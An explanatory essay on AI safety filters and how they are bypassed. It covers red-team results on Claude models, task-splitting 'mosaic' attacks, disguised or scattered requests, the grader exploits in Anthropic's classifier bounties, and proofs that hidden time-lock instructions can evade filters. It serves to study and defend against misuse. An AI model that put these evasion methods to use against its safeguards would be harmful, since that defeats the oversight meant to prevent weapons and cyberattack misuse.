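Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but one turned out to be work that Anthropic permits. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into smaller requests that were each acceptable, without revealing the overall aim. Six of those produced no working attack. The other four succeeded only with help from a second, less capable model and a lot of manual work on each task.

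Splitting a harmful job into separate requests differs from using the shared prompts of 2023 because the model judges each request correctly. Explaining a type of software flaw or writing a small utility is ordinary work for a programmer. Training the model to refuse such requests would stop some attackers but also turn away many people who repair software.

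## Filters on what a language model reads and writes, 2023 to 2026

Developers can also put separate filters around a language model to check prompts and answers. Social networks faced a similar task earlier, because they had to judge what their own users wrote and could not do so with a list of blocked web addresses. Many began with a list of forbidden words.

### Altered spellings on Instagram

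In the early 2010s Instagram stopped returning search results for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and put warnings on others. Users responded by changing the spelling. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that Instagram had restricted 17 of the most popular tags. A follow-up using the same posts, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (2017), counted 672 altered spellings, about 40 for each original. In 51% of the posts, users included at least one altered tag and none of the originals, so a filter that matched only the 17 original tags would have missed them.

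That share may be too high, because Instagram's ban kept the researchers from searching for many of the original tags, so they had to start from tags it had not banned.

The restrictions failed and may also have done harm. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), which summarises the research, reports that people used the altered tags more than they had used the originals. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts under the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. But the most committed users may also have been the most likely to learn a new spelling, in which case the difference reflects who used the altered tags more than any change the ban caused in them. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to organisations that offer help.

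*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later stopped using hashtags and other written clues altogether, which left a word filter with nothing to match. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found altered terms on TikTok next to mainstream and recovery tags, where someone looking for help could come across them.

### From spelling to meaning

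A word filter compares characters, so one changed letter produces a word that isn't on the list. A classifier built from a language model can work on meaning instead. The underlying model has learned from text that includes misspellings and translations, and it turns passages with similar meanings into similar sets of numbers. Training on labelled examples then teaches the classifier which combinations of numbers to block. A misspelt or reworded request usually produces numbers close to those of the original, so one training example can cover many wordings that a list would have to include separately.

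*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for cleaning training text, one of them a word list, with three model-based guardrails. All four filters passed 257,210 sentences, of which each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800, or 1.5% to 4.2%. More than two-thirds of the flags that Meta's Llama-Guard raised on these sentences concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters covers. These counts measure how often the tools disagreed, so they don't show which tool was right. The guardrails' verdicts also correlated with the word list's, so the newer tools may still depend partly on alarming words.

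### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of filters that work on meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to permit and restrict. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known kinds of jailbreak. The developers also include ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers learn not to block it. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

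An input classifier checks the whole prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 and the first four estimates were 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.71, the user would see three tokens.

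Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and invited 405 people to look for one. About 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's full detail, the most successful tester answered six questions across all their reports.

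One report did appear to succeed completely. The classifier had caught the answers, but a fault in the installation let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. In other high-scoring reports, testers exploited the automatic grader, which gave points for matching a checklist. They got very long answers, which matched more items because of their length, or reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores implied.

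The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. For a later version, limited to chemical weapons, the developers wrote more rules about harmless content and readjusted the thresholds. This version added 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data from 86% to below 5%. But that test used a fixed set of attacks, just as the early web-filter tests used fixed lists of addresses, and nobody had spent thousands of hours trying to beat this version.

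### The second generation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the original design. Testers had scattered a request through harmless text, or had got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Classifiers that check the prompt and the answer separately can miss both tricks, so Anthropic built an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the prompt.

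Such tricks make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions correctly, but it scored 49% under one attack of this kind and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score 25%. A novice probably wouldn't notice the mistakes, though a chemist might.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To save money, Anthropic added a cheaper first check that screens every exchange and passes on only suspicious ones. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, which reuses numbers the main model computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In the paper's worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion,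 or about 21,000 times as many. The probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score combined the scores from both, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

In the table below, a break is "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
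|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. Its savings are large, and it refuses only about one request in 2,000. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker, because the counts of breaks are so small. If it had been no better than the original pair of classifiers, testers would have found 3.7 breaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

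The bounty programme also didn't attract the most capable attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### The theoretical limits of filtering

Several researchers argue that no filter can recognise everything a capable model can express, though a better-engineered one might miss fewer attacks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) begin their argument in *LLM Censorship* with requests for computer code. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can correctly determine what every possible program will do. A filter that had to judge from the text alone whether a program was harmful would face the same limit. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers,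 which have limited memory, but point out that antivirus companies struggle with the same problem in practice.

Their argument about disguised answers also applies to texts of limited length. Suppose that a user can have the model recode its answer in any reversible way, and that the filter checks only the answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be a forbidden one in code, so the filter would have to block everything or nothing. The argument depends on both assumptions. An exchange classifier also checks the prompt, and Claude's lower scores in Anthropic's tests suggest that disguise makes models perform considerably worse.

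It is harder to stop a user from splitting a harmful request into harmless ones, as testers of Claude Fable 5.1 did. Glukhov and colleagues call these smaller requests "mosaic prompts" and point out that a user can make them in separate conversations, so a filter never checks them together. They acknowledge that the user has to know in advance which parts to ask for and how to combine them, which makes the approach far more useful to an expert than to a novice.

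Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start instead from the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it guards. The filter has to use less, since otherwise the developer could use it to answer the questions. Ball and colleagues prove that some models can act on harmful instructions hidden in a prompt that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from an innocent one.

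Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that keeps a message hidden until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the version they use, the solver has to find

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring a number r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating this t times. There is no known shortcut unless one knows the two prime numbers whose product is n. Whoever sets the puzzle chooses those primes and can prepare the answer quickly. The model has time for all t steps. A filter that has time for far fewer can't solve the puzzle, and the prompt containing it looks like any other.

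The proof assumes that no shortcut exists, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed to find such puzzles and obey their contents. They admit that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived flaws sometimes become real ones, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that exploited a weakness once regarded as theoretical to take more than $60 million. They also prove that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, in cases where neither can determine what harm an answer would cause in the world.

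Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) likewise argues for using the model's internal states, which outside filters ignore. Anthropic's probe uses these states. The main model produces them after any decoding it has done, so the argument about a slower outside filter doesn't directly apply to the probe. But nobody has proved that a probe would recognise every harmful request.

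*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) sets out when a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce any text, this requires a procedure that can always decide whether an output is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, unlike a ban on "any program that would do harm when run", but Instagram's experience suggests that enforcing a word list perfectly may achieve little. Software can still perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions, such as sending a file out of the building, if it observes every action and can stop each one in time.

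Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. A filter can misjudge infinitely many possible texts and still almost never misjudge the ones people write. They add that a low average gives little reassurance when attackers choose the texts. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses by attackers, σ their success rate and λ the smallest loss from a success. If one use in a million were hostile, one hostile use in 100 succeeded and each success cost at least $100 million, the expected loss would be at least $1 per use, counting the harmless uses.

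There is weak experimental evidence of a floor on the rate of harmful answers. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that giving a filter more computing power reduced the rate until it levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining answers may have been harmless text containing an alarming word. Their filters were also much simpler than Anthropic's.

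Despite these limits, a filter on a narrow subject can work well. A classifier for chemical weapons can ignore most of what people discuss, and its developers can concentrate their examples on a small area. Someone who copies a prompt from a forum doesn't set cryptographic puzzles or know which parts of a weapon to ask about separately. A newly published trick could still help such a user until the developers retrained the classifier.

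### When the same trick beats two filters

Companies often respond to imperfect filters by using several. Suppose that two filters each miss 5% of attacks, and that either can block a request alone. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. If both miss the same attacks, 5% get through and the second filter adds no protection. Most cases will fall in between.

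| Share of one filter's misses that the other also misses | Attacks that pass both | Out of 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 40% | 2% | 200 |
| 100% (same trick beats both) | 5% | 500 |

In a sample of the 2025 bounty testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's refusal training alone. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed. Judging how independently the two classifiers failed would also require the output classifier's miss rate when used alone. Refusal training contributed little, since even a model without it gave a useful answer only 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this rate was low because the testers had changed their questions so much to get past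 the classifiers that few answers contained the forbidden information.

Buying a second guardrail doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compared three guardrails and found that two gave similar verdicts, while Llama-Guard differed from both. Anthropic had more success by varying the method. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with those of a separate classifier. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it cost less to run.

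A filter that can block requests on its own adds its own mistakes on harmless requests. A cascade avoids much of this because the system refuses only when a larger classifier confirms what a low-compute first check flagged. But an attack then needs to get past only one of the two. If each independently missed 5% of attacks, a simple cascade would miss 9.75%. Anthropic addressed this by making the first check very sensitive. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first check flagged about 10% of all traffic, and the larger classifier cleared nearly all of it.

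### Accounts, vetted customers and training data

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem and using measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which don't depend on judging each text correctly.

An account's history can show misuse that isn't apparent from a single prompt. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and a company reviews every account with five flags in a month. If false flags fall at random, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests in a month has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of a review. Someone who makes 200 jailbreak attempts, half of them flagged, will trigger a review almost immediately. Anthropic's testers made more than 50,000 attempts for each high-risk break, which would be very hard to do if the company closed accounts after a few flags.

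False flags are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist may set off the same filter every working day, so a company that banned accounts automatically would lose some of its most legitimate users. People can also get around bans by returning under another name, as some Australian children did after losing their social media accounts, or by spreading their requests over several accounts from the start.

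Only the AI companies know how often this happens. Reddit offers a rough comparison. In 2015 it closed several communities devoted to hatred, rather than banning words. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* summarises research in which participants who stayed active on the site cut their hate speech by at least 80%. That looks much better than Instagram's result, but it excludes anyone who moved to another site.

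Vetted access is an allowlist of customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets a security firm establish once that its work is legitimate, instead of trying to show it in every prompt. Students and independent researchers, who may find it harder to qualify, are left with Fable. Anthropic also has to trust everyone inside an approved organisation, and hospital staff have readily shared logins when work was urgent.

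A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

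The effect was probably small because exploiting a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as repairing one, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be an excellent programmer. Removing material may work better when the danger comes from a few obscure facts that a model couldn't work out from what else it learned.

### Open models as a way round the filter

Moonshot had a particular reason to change the model itself. K3 and K3.1 Pro are open-weight models, so anyone can download their weights (the numbers learned in training) and run them on other hardware. A filter on Moonshot's own servers has no effect on those copies, as Forkast noted after the company released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Similarly, a school's network filter has no effect on a pupil using mobile data.

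K3's refusals gave little protection once the filter was gone. TechInformed reported that British and American government agencies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Using K3 privately is harder than taking out a phone. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, and running the model takes far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would need to rent hardware or find a company that hosts it. These obstacles may deter casual users, just as age checks reduced searches for Pornhub even though free alternatives were easy to find. They wouldn't stop a criminal group with some money, and one host with weak rules could serve many people.

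Closed models also had abilities that K3 lacked. In one set of 41 tests by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 never developed an attack that could hijack the target, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20 tests. The testers had turned off the closed models' filters, so the results show abilities that those filters are meant to keep from users. For anything K3 could already do, a filter on a closed model adds much less protection, because a determined user can use K3 instead.

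The gap can close quickly. On Moonshot's test, its open models went from 33.3% to 81% within months. The company reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so someone who found K3.1 Pro too limited for hacking could download a slightly better model from a competitor. Moonshot can change its next release, but it can't repair or recall the copies people already have.
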